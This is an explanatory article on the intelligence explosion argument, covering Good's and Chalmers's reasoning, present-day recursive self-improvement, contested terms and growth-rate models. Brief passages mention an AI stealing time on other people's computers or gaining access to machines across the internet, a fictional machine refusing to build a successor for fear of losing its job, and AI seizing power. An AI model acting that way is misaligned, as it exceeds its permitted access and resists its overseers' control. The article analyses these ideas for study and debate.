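# The Intelligence Explosion Argument: Exponentially Self-Improving AI and Its Assumptions

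## The intelligence explosion argument and its premises

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) to far above the human level. Capability means what a system can do, measured by its success on tasks. The argument for expecting such growth starts from the observation that designing AI systems is intellectual work, so an AI that became good enough at intellectual work could design AI systems. It could then help build a better AI, which would also be a better designer. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement and its possible end point superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

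The British statistician I. J. Good published the standard statement of the argument in 1965. For decades afterwards, people discussed it mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at privately organised workshops. It has since moved to the centre of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for one. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems. They describe an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less.

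The argument is short, but it contains several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Knowing how developers make an AI system today helps to distinguish these claims.

### How developers make and improve an AI model

The leading systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable numerical values. A computer sets these values during training by running examples through the network, measuring how far each output is from the target, and adjusting the values slightly to reduce the error. A language model first trains on vast quantities of text, and its target is the next fragment of that text. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may show it worked examples, or give it problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts, and reinforce whatever led to the successful ones. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from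 heise online, summarises scientists' findings that developers increasingly rely on post-training for their gains.

All of this takes compute (computing power). According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025. A run can last three months or more. Because a failed run on that scale is expensive, researchers first test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate from the results.

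A new model can improve on the last one because it was trained on more or better chips, on better data, or with a better algorithm, meaning a better network design or training procedure. Algorithmic progress often makes training more efficient. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Each of these gains takes a great deal of labour, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

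AI can help with almost every step of this process. It can write training code, run experiments and propose new ones. It can produce training data, because a model's successful attempts at a problem can be used to train it further. It can also help engineers design chips and search for better algorithms. Researchers have already used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the basic operation of neural networks. Some of these contributions improve later AI systems much sooner than others. As Chan and colleagues point out, a better model can be used to develop its successor almost as soon as it exists, whereas a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction, which usually take years.

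### Good's argument and the word "unquestionably"

In 1951, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, a remark that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places at the start of this line of thought. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed a mechanism in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Once people had designed a good enough machine, he argued, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly" follow.

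Six years later, Good (1965) gave the famous version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit that condition when they quote the passage.

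Good's reasoning is close to a matter of definition up to the word "unquestionably". If a machine beats everyone at all intellectual work, it beats everyone at designing machines. People designed this machine, so a better designer should be able to design something better than it. This gives us one better machine, but an explosion needs the step to repeat. Good's text does not spell out that repetition, though Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reads it as implicit, with the first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each more able than its maker.

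Even if the process repeated forever, it might not produce an explosion, because the steps might shrink. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the second 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first machine's makers. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the open question as how large the returns are when an AI uses its gains in intelligence to gain more, and whether those returns last.

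Good also doesn't specify in the passage how quickly a machine must produce its successor. A machine that took thirty years would satisfy every premise he stated, but few people would call the result an explosion.

Good was more careful on other points than the famous passage suggests. He guessed that simulating all the neurons of a human brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would raise more than a small fraction of that without first having the machine to show for it. He also gave a reason to expect no long pause at the human level. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, though he gave no derivation for the factor of two. He also considered that a machine might not want a successor, citing a science fiction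 story in which one refuses to design a better machine for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. He labelled his conclusions as opinion, including the one that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful early treatment. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to write it as premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent would have to point to the premise that fails. He begins with three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human lies beyond a mouse. The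 argument then runs:

1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every line, meaning roughly that nothing keeps people or machines from using the abilities they have.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to do the same, and faster.

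The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method used to create the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more faithful emulation still only copies the original brain. Machine learning seems different, because whoever builds a human-level AI this way can then improve the learning algorithm or run the learning for longer.

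The step to AI++ restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Each system in the series can create one significantly more intelligent than itself, so after enough rounds the series reaches superintelligence. The induction assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most promising point for an opponent to attack.

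Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of the later steps. His conclusion could therefore come true through a transition lasting a couple of generations. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

In the phrase "absent defeaters," Chalmers uses "defeaters" only for things that keep intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. If the word covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly empty, because it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might decide against building such systems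 or pass laws to stop others from building them, and an AI+ might conclude that a more intelligent successor was against its own interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. When he discussed active prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States government would probably not attempt it, for fear that a foreign power would develop such systems first.

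By contrast, if gains in intelligence shrink from one generation to the next, the premise itself is false because the systems lack the ability in question. Shrinking gains are therefore not a defeater in this sense.

All three levels also assume that intelligence is a single thing on which any two systems can be compared. Many people doubt this, but Chalmers shows that the argument works without it. It can instead start from any capacity, such as programming ability, that lets systems with more of it create systems with more still. If that capacity keeps growing, any other capacity that reliably rises with it will grow too. Chalmers leaves open whether scientific ability, or skill in warfare or peacemaking, rises with programming ability.

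### The premises in terms of present-day AI

People long pictured the self-improvement loop as a single program modifying itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) connects this picture with Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of a "seed AI" whose improvements enlarge its own capacity to improve. In the fast scenario that Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on clusters of other people's computers. The reference article on the forum LessWrong gives a similar example in which an AI begins by gaining access to machines across the internet. This picture suits a neural network less well than a program made of readable source code, because the network's abilities lie in billions of learned numbers. Researchers now discuss a process in which many copies of a model write code, run experiments and prepare data to produce a new model, which then takes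 over the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises that this process also involves people, automated tests and data centres. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that modifies its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system.

Restated for this setting, the argument has four premises:

1. AI comes to match the best people at designing AI.
2. Better AI speeds up further improvement by enough to outrun diminishing returns.
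3. The hardware for this exists, or developers can obtain it in time.
4. There is much room for capability above the human level.

If all four are true and no defeater intervenes, AI capability rises rapidly to far above the human level.

Matching the best people at designing AI is a narrower but higher standard than Chalmers's human-level AI. The system need not be good at anything unrelated to the job, but it must match the best researcher rather than the average human, including in judging which problems deserve work and which results to trust. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI might automate this occupation before most others. The work is almost entirely digital, many of its results are easy to score, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Self-improvement can begin well before AI reaches this standard, since a model that does a tenth of the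 work already contributes something to its successor. But as long as people do an essential part of the work, their pace limits the overall rate of progress.

The premise about diminishing returns is true only if the gains from AI outpace the factors that slow research, for many rounds in succession. Each generation of AI adds to the effective research workforce, because the new systems are more numerous, faster or more skilled, and that larger workforce produces the next generation. But research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, and extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts. Chan and colleagues list other frictions. Some tasks may resist automation. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole would go only ten times faster. Some processes, such as a three-month training run, also take time to finish. If a company's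 research permanently doubled in speed but got no faster after that, this would be recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but not an intelligence explosion.

The argument needs a hardware premise because AI systems that do research need compute to run, to test their ideas and to train their successors, all at the same time. The premise could hold if the chips already installed are enough, with better algorithms getting ever more out of them. Researchers call that case a software intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because software improvements can feed back into research so quickly. The premise could also hold if the stock of chips grows fast enough, perhaps because AI also speeds up chip design and factory construction. The new chips would have to arrive before progress stalls. A chip factory that opens later might restart the improvements, but the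 result would be a series of separate advances with waits between them.

The argument requires substantial room for intelligence above the human level, a premise that is easy to overlook because Good took it for granted. If the best possible scientist were only slightly better than the best human one, the feedback loop could work perfectly and still produce only a large population of very good artificial scientists. That would change the world considerably, but the gap between those systems and humans would be far smaller than the gap between humans and mice. There must also be room for improvement in abilities that matter outside the laboratory. This is another form of Chalmers's question about linked capacities, since systems could become superb at designing AI systems and remain mediocre at, for example, politics.

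So far the argument yields a prediction about machines, and it implies nothing yet about who gains power or whether anyone loses control. Many people who discuss the intelligence explosion do draw conclusions of that kind. They conclude, for instance, that whoever sets off the process first could become unassailable, or that society will get no second chance to correct a mistake. Such conclusions need a further premise:

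5. The gap between the leading AI and everyone else opens faster than others can respond.

The others may be rival companies, governments, safety researchers, or the public. Pace matters to them because the same delay leaves them further behind when progress is faster. Suppose a rival is always six months behind the leader. If capability on some scale doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. Ord gives this widening of an existing lead as one reason why recursive self-improvement could produce a winner-takes-all contest. He adds that larger jumps between successive models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate ones.

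Whether others can respond depends on their own delays as well as the speed of AI. A software company might answer an AI-assisted attack with an AI-assisted repair the same afternoon. Medical responses are slower. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. The gap premise can also fail while the other four hold. If rivals obtain each advance soon after the leader does, by theft, imitation or purchase, many parties could go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time.

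## Why the debate distinguishes self-improving AI from AI in general

The word "AI" covers a chess engine, a chatbot and a hypothetical system that designs and trains its own successor. A chess engine can beat every human player, but it gets stronger only when its programmers release a new version. The claim that AI improves only as fast as its engineers work is true of the chess engine, but not of a system that does the engineers' work. Similarly, a safety test of a chatbot stays informative for as long as people use that chatbot, whereas a system that builds successors could be obsolete before the testers finish. Such a system would also pose different strategic problems, so people who worry about it want a name for it.

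Writers on the subject have not settled on one term. Some use "recursively self-improving AI", which describes a process, and others use "superintelligence", which describes a level of ability. "Exponentially self-improving AI" is an informal description that does not imply a specific growth law, since a system could improve itself more slowly or more quickly than exponentially. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 28 publications, from Good's 1965 paper to June 2026. Most of the terms in the survey appeared only once. The few that spread include "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement" and "explosive growth", and their meanings shifted as they did.

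### Mechanisms, outcomes and speeds

Much of the confusion comes from treating a word for a mechanism as though it were a word for an outcome or a speed.

| Term | What it names | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | A starting point | An AI good enough at AI programming to begin a process of self-improvement that could end in superintelligence |
| Recursive self-improvement | A mechanism | AI contributes to making better AI, which then contributes more |
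| Intelligence explosion | A mechanism with a speed and an outcome | Rapid, self-reinforcing growth of capability to far above the human level |
| Takeoff | A transition, of disputed speed | The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence |
| Foom | A speed, usually with a place | A takeoff within weeks or hours, inside a single system or project |
| Singularity | An outcome or a growth rate | A time of change so fast that past experience is no guide, or economic growth beyond some threshold |
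| Superintelligence | An outcome | AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work |

An AI can improve itself without becoming superintelligent. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked with rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the ones it used for rewriting. As Yudkowsky recounts in *recursion magic*, it eventually ran out of useful changes to make. Human engineers might also reach superintelligence through ordinary research before AI contributes much. AISafety.info, a reference site on AI risk, reports that Yudkowsky once expected self-improvement to drive the decisive leap but now thinks ordinary engineering may produce large enough leaps first. The site also points out that a seed AI need not be generally intelligent, since it might start with great skill at programming AI but without a human's range of abilities.

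In a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean the rise, in one place and over weeks or hours, of a system far smarter than anything else, which could quickly make advances that would take people decades. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him at length, objected mainly to the idea that this would happen in one place. Hanson also expected very fast change eventually, but spread across many organisations.

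"Singularity" has the widest range of meanings. Among the definitions that Cunningham quotes, Vernor Vinge's from 1993 is a point at which people must discard their old models of the world. The economist William Nordhaus defined it in 2021 as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the word in 2019 for machine intelligence or economic growth that becomes unbounded in finite time. If the world economy grew by 25 percent next year, that would meet Nordhaus's definition but not Aghion, Jones and Jones's, and it would fall short of the 30 percent that Tom Davidson set as the threshold for "explosive growth."

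### Two senses of "recursive self-improvement"

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, and whether it has begun depends on which one is meant. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which he co-wrote, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and concludes, "We are not there yet". In *Import AI 460*, an issue of his newsletter from the same month, Clark (2026) called this the "maximalist" version and put the chance of it by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. He also described a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies' own productivity begins to speed up in a compounding way. He thought this version had already started at Anthropic, though he called his evidence suggestive and not conclusive.

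Other people use the phrase even more loosely. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, whether or not the speed-up compounds. OpenAI announced "early signs" of it in present systems. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, many observers replied that carrying out engineers' requests is far from managing the whole effort. The public may have something else in mind. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, contrasts the popular image of a malicious program that reshapes its own mind overnight with engineers' use of the term for automating research tasks such as choosing training data and diagnosing errors.

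A headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean only that programmers are working faster. The ambiguity also matters for rules. Ta Nea reports that around the start of December 2026, Anthropic said it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to create the model's successors. To apply such a rule, the company has to decide which of its staff's everyday uses of a model count as creating a successor. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the general problem of distinguishing routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

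Forecasters have tried to avoid the phrase by specifying when AI research would count as fully automated, but Cunningham's survey shows that they don't agree on this either. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defined "AI systems for AI R&D automation", or ASARA, as systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. That same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used the name for AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A company could automate every research job with one system per person, working at human speed, and still have only 1/900 of the research capacity this second definition requires.

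Ajeya Cotra's 2026 milestones define "automated" more carefully, by what would happen to a field if its people or its AIs vanished. At "adequacy", the AIs could just barely keep the work going without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the humans. At "supremacy", the field would become more productive if the humans left. An AI that autonomously designs its own successor, as Clark's maximalist definition requires, might have reached only adequacy, in which case its owners could let it work alone but would get better results by keeping their researchers.

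### Four test cases

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes ordinary self-improvement, which makes a system better at some task, from recursive self-improvement, which also makes it "better at getting better". Buying more memory is ordinary self-improvement because the system speeds up without becoming more skilled at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster kind of memory would count as recursive. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) adds that the system must keep its modifications and use the revised version in the next round.

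A compiler that compiles itself can improve itself, but it hardly improves the process of improvement. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. If a programmer writes one in its own language and runs it on its own code, the product is a faster compiler with the same logic, so a second run finds the same speed-ups and produces the same output. Yudkowsky noticed an exception. If the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried every possible optimisation, a faster version will try more of them. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, it then does 20 percent more optimising in the time allowed, which raises the total gain to 24 percent. The next pass brings the gain to 24.8 percent, and the total never exceeds 25 percent. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures for a similar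 process are 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second and, after a few more, nothing. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky likens the self-optimising compiler to an investor who buys a single bond and never buys another.

A chatbot that checks its draft and corrects a mistake does even less to improve itself. The user gets a better answer, but the network's learned numbers stay the same, so the next user gets the same model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), calls this bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed outside standard. It often fails to improve even the answer. The survey cites Huang and colleagues, who found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. But if developers train the model on its corrected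 answers, the gain lasts, and the improved model can produce better examples for the next round of training. This is a real loop, but the quality of the model's self-made examples and scores limits how much it can learn.

People disagree about whether it counts as self-improvement when engineers develop AI with coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise code with some independence). When Anthropic's staff use its model Claude to write the code that trains the next Claude, a better model speeds up the work that produces its successor, but people still set the aims and judge the results. Yampolskiy classed such teams of humans and machines as "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubted that one could really speak of self-improvement while the scientists themselves remained unenhanced. A researcher named Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), denies that using AI in this way is genuine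 recursive self-improvement. Yang says that people decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that the AI is too poor a judge of its own work, so the loop might halt after a single round without them.

Clark's word "prosaic" fits this case if the gains compound. If a coding tool doubled every engineer's speed once, but its successors were no better at helping with AI research, it would resemble the compiler. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise says that AI doing a growing share of the work does not demonstrate a sustained process, because improving one component may not improve the system's general research ability.

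A model that designs and trains its successor unaided would satisfy both Anthropic's definition and Clark's maximalist one. Yampolskiy's test also requires the successor to be better at designing AI. If the successor were superb at law but no better at AI research, the recursion would stop after one improvement. Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard for open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system changes the criteria of improvement as well as itself. Under their definition, a model that kept building successors to score well on a benchmark fixed by people would still be doing bounded self-refinement, even if the result was superintelligent. It seems odd to call that bounded, but "open-ended" in the technical literature is not a synonym for "explosive".

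*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve, and nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed concern bounded self-improvement. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a small approximation called A-Evolve-Training, which ran four rounds of experiments on how to train a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). The system used the results of each round to change its approach to the next, and the model's benchmark scores rose modestly. By that account, however, the system was improving another model, and the gains did not feed back into the system itself.

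### Whether the special category is needed

People have long objected that self-improvement is nothing new. Farming fed more inventors, some of whom improved farming, and engineers use computers to design faster computers. Hanson pointed out that many innovations have widened the range of things people could deliberately improve, and asked why only changes to a mind's own architecture should count as "recursive". Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades, citing reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, in which a program generates variants of a solution and keeps the better ones. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, supports laws against handing control of AI development to AI, but raises the concern that a vague fear of recursion will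 lead governments to restrict the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI.

Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that none of the historical loops changed how human brains work. Agriculture and science only gave those brains more knowledge and better tools. By contrast, an AI that finds a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories can start using that algorithm to think. He added that people have to accept that the two kinds of loop are different before they can argue about whether they behave alike. Hanson replied that almost anything can be described as either unprecedented or familiar, so what matters is which description predicts better.

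Both seem right. The distinction is real, but it does not show that the new loop will be stronger than the old ones. The loops also differ in speed. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky acknowledged that people who altered the genes for their children's brains would also be improving the improvers. But they would have to wait about 18 years for each generation to grow up, whereas a company can train a new model in months.

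A separate complaint is that writers can use "self-improving" to give an AI whatever abilities their story needs, without explaining how it gained them. The remedy is to ask what exactly improved. An AI might gain from faster hardware, further training, better code, more copies of itself or simply more money, and each of these has its own costs and delays. Someone who predicts a thousandfold gain should be able to say roughly how much of it comes from each source. Several of these sources would also fail Yampolskiy's test, since an AI that rents more computers has not learned anything about designing AI. The objection is a good one, but it applies only to careless use of the phrase.

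Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Salvaggio starts from a remark by Chen and colleagues that every improvement loop amounts to a claim "that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A coding model improves because automatic tests can mark its answers right or wrong. This does not show that the model is getting better at choosing research questions, for which no such test exists. Copies of one model also share the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Yampolskiy had raised a more philosophical version of the question. If repeated rewriting replaces most of a program's source code, it is hard to say what has improved "itself", and he suggested that the S in RSI might stand for "source-code" instead. That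 name fits poorly now that the leading systems are neural networks.

The intelligence explosion argument requires the product of each round of improvement to do the work of the next, but it doesn't require a single self that endures throughout. One can define the self-improving system as a single model or as a whole company, including its data centres and staff, as long as the definition stays the same. A company's models can improve partly because it bought more chips, and an observer who attributes the whole improvement to the models will overestimate the strength of the feedback loop. This reply doesn't resolve Salvaggio's worry about the signal, which concerns whether the loop would work at all.

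The most radical critics think the category is unnecessary. In their view, making AI better is one job among many, and AI will become good at it at around the time it becomes good at other skilled work. Research would then speed up over years, with people contributing in fewer and fewer places and rival firms continuing to adopt one another's methods. No distinct "self-improving AI" would appear. This view has gained support as AI has learned to program much as people do, with the same tools, instead of through some alien insight into its own code. But even if AI automated AI research and accountancy on the same day, the two would still differ, because a better AI researcher can make a better AI researcher. AISafety.info notes that Paul Christiano, a prominent advocate of the gradual view, regards an intelligence explosion as "very likely". The gradual view does undermine the assumption of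 a sharp line between self-improving AI and other AI, so a law that took effect on the day AI became self-improving would be very hard to apply.

### Disputes over "slow takeoff" and "superintelligence"

Many people now regret Christiano's term "slow takeoff." In 2018, he defined it as a takeoff in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas Hanson estimated in 2008 that the world economy doubled in about 15 years. A "slow" takeoff would therefore involve the fastest global growth in history. It could also arrive earlier than a fast one, because AI would start helping with AI research sooner if progress were gradual. Policymakers who hear "slow" are likely to think they have plenty of time.

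Critics have proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, or the older pair "soft" and "hard". Others doubt that any pair of opposites is clear enough. Some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, others only if it lasts more than ten years, and progress could be smooth and still go from useful research assistants to superintelligence within a year. These critics would rather name a starting point and an end point and say how many months they expect between them, which is clumsier but lets two people find out whether they disagree.

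The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence", which AISafety.info quotes, requires an intellect to outperform people by a wide margin in nearly every field, and Chalmers's comparison with humans and mice set a standard at least as high. Some writers on AI risk complain that people now use the word more loosely, for systems that beat most humans at some tasks, a standard that a pocket calculator would meet. One proposal is to stop defending the word and use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is vastly smarter than humanity as a whole. Its supporters reason that people will always want a short name for moderately superhuman systems, and that an awkward phrase is more likely to keep its meaning because nobody will want to use it casually. The comparison with humanity as a whole also matters because an AI somewhat more intelligent than any single person could still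 lose a contest against thousands of experts working together.

Opponents see no reason to give up a word whose established meaning is the right one. They also object that "overwhelming" conflates how intelligent a system is with how well defended the world is against it. The same AI might overwhelm a society with poor computer security but fail against one that had prepared. For people worried about AI seizing power, "takeover-capable AI" names the danger directly, and such a system need not be superintelligent. "Overwhelming superintelligence" also doesn't cover an AI that people can still control but that could build one they cannot. Keeping that AI away from large amounts of computing power might be a sufficient safeguard.

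Longer labels avoid some of these problems. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses "superintelligent AI researcher" for an AI vastly better than the best human AI researchers, and "artificial superintelligence" only for one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. With these terms, a person can say that a company has built a superintelligent AI researcher that still gives mediocre political advice. The word "superintelligence" alone makes that possibility easy to miss.

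## Exponential growth and faster forms of growth

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, and it can be slow. In a 2018 post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". A feedback loop can produce exponential growth or something slower or faster, depending on how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next.

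### One equation, several kinds of growth

A common model of the loop is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes the feedback. If r is 1, doubling the AI's capability doubles the speed of improvement. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, and if r is above 1, it more than doubles. The table starts every case at a capability of 1 and sets k to 1 per year.

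| r | Capability after t years | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite | – | – |

With r at 0.5, every improvement speeds up the next one, but capability reaches only 36 in the time that exponential growth takes to reach 22,000. With r at 2, capability reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and 100 with four days left in the year. It becomes infinite at the end of the year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord calls growth towards one "singular". The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 had this effect, and then that any exponent above 1 does.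 With an exponent of 1.01, capability still becomes infinite, but not until year 100.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. An equation that goes to infinity can still describe part of a process well, just as an exponential describes an animal population until food runs short. If capability rose a millionfold along such a curve and then levelled off, the curve would be a good guide to nearly everything that mattered, even if it fitted for only a few months.

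Some models derive the exponent from assumptions about research. In these models, A is efficiency, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The exponent is then 1 + λ − β. λ is 1 if doubling the workforce doubles its output, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is singular whenever λ is larger than β, so researchers who estimate the strength of the loop are trying to find out which of the two is larger.

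### Roth's toy model and the replies

In *Takeoff Speed* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Roth used a similar model to question the intelligence explosion. His imaginary AI does research at a speed proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence depends on all the research it has done so far. How its intelligence grows over time then depends on how much intelligence an extra unit of research adds.

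If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, it grows exponentially. In a model with discrete steps, it doubles at each step, and after a thousand steps it is a number with more than 300 digits. Roth then introduced diminishing returns. If intelligence is the square root of accumulated research, so that doubling it takes four times as much research, it grows linearly. If it is the logarithm of accumulated research, it is still below 17 after a million steps. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

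His algebra is correct, but people who replied to the post on an AI forum disputed what he counted as "no diminishing returns". In his proportional case, each discovery adds the same amount of intelligence. One commenter thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for each trick to raise efficiency by about 10 percent, whatever the current level. If each unit of research raises intelligence by 10 percent, Roth's equations give singular growth. The intelligence of an AI that initially made one discovery a year would become infinite after about ten and a half years. Roth agreed that his linear case becomes more plausible if breakthroughs are multiplicative, and said he had not thought of this.

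A passage that Roth set out to criticise contains the same assumption. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined an AI that makes forty breakthroughs a year and becomes 10 percent faster with each. The first breakthrough takes about nine days, and each later wait is shorter than the one before by the same fraction, so infinitely many breakthroughs would take only about 100 days. Alexander called this loop exponential, but it is singular, which is much more extreme than the exponential growth Roth was testing.

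The commenter also objected that Roth had held the number of computers fixed. In standard economic models, a civilisation can invest in machines as well as ideas, and then even weak returns to research can lead to a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) had worked out such a case. If the world's computing power grows in proportion to its knowledge, and computers produce the knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If both the number of computers and the power of each grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. The commenter accepted that building the machines might stretch the process from weeks to years.

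History offers some support for fast growth. The commenter pointed out that the long-run record of technological progress looks more like a curve heading for a singularity than an exponential. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. This shows that a feedback loop can keep accelerating across a very wide range. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because the population loop worked by producing more people, while a software loop would be limited to the chips available.

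### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation dA/dt = kA^r allows no growth between exponential and singular. Capability A grows exponentially if r is exactly 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time if r is even slightly higher. Ord shows that this gap is a peculiarity of the equation. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise without limit. The rate can do this without capability ever becoming infinite.

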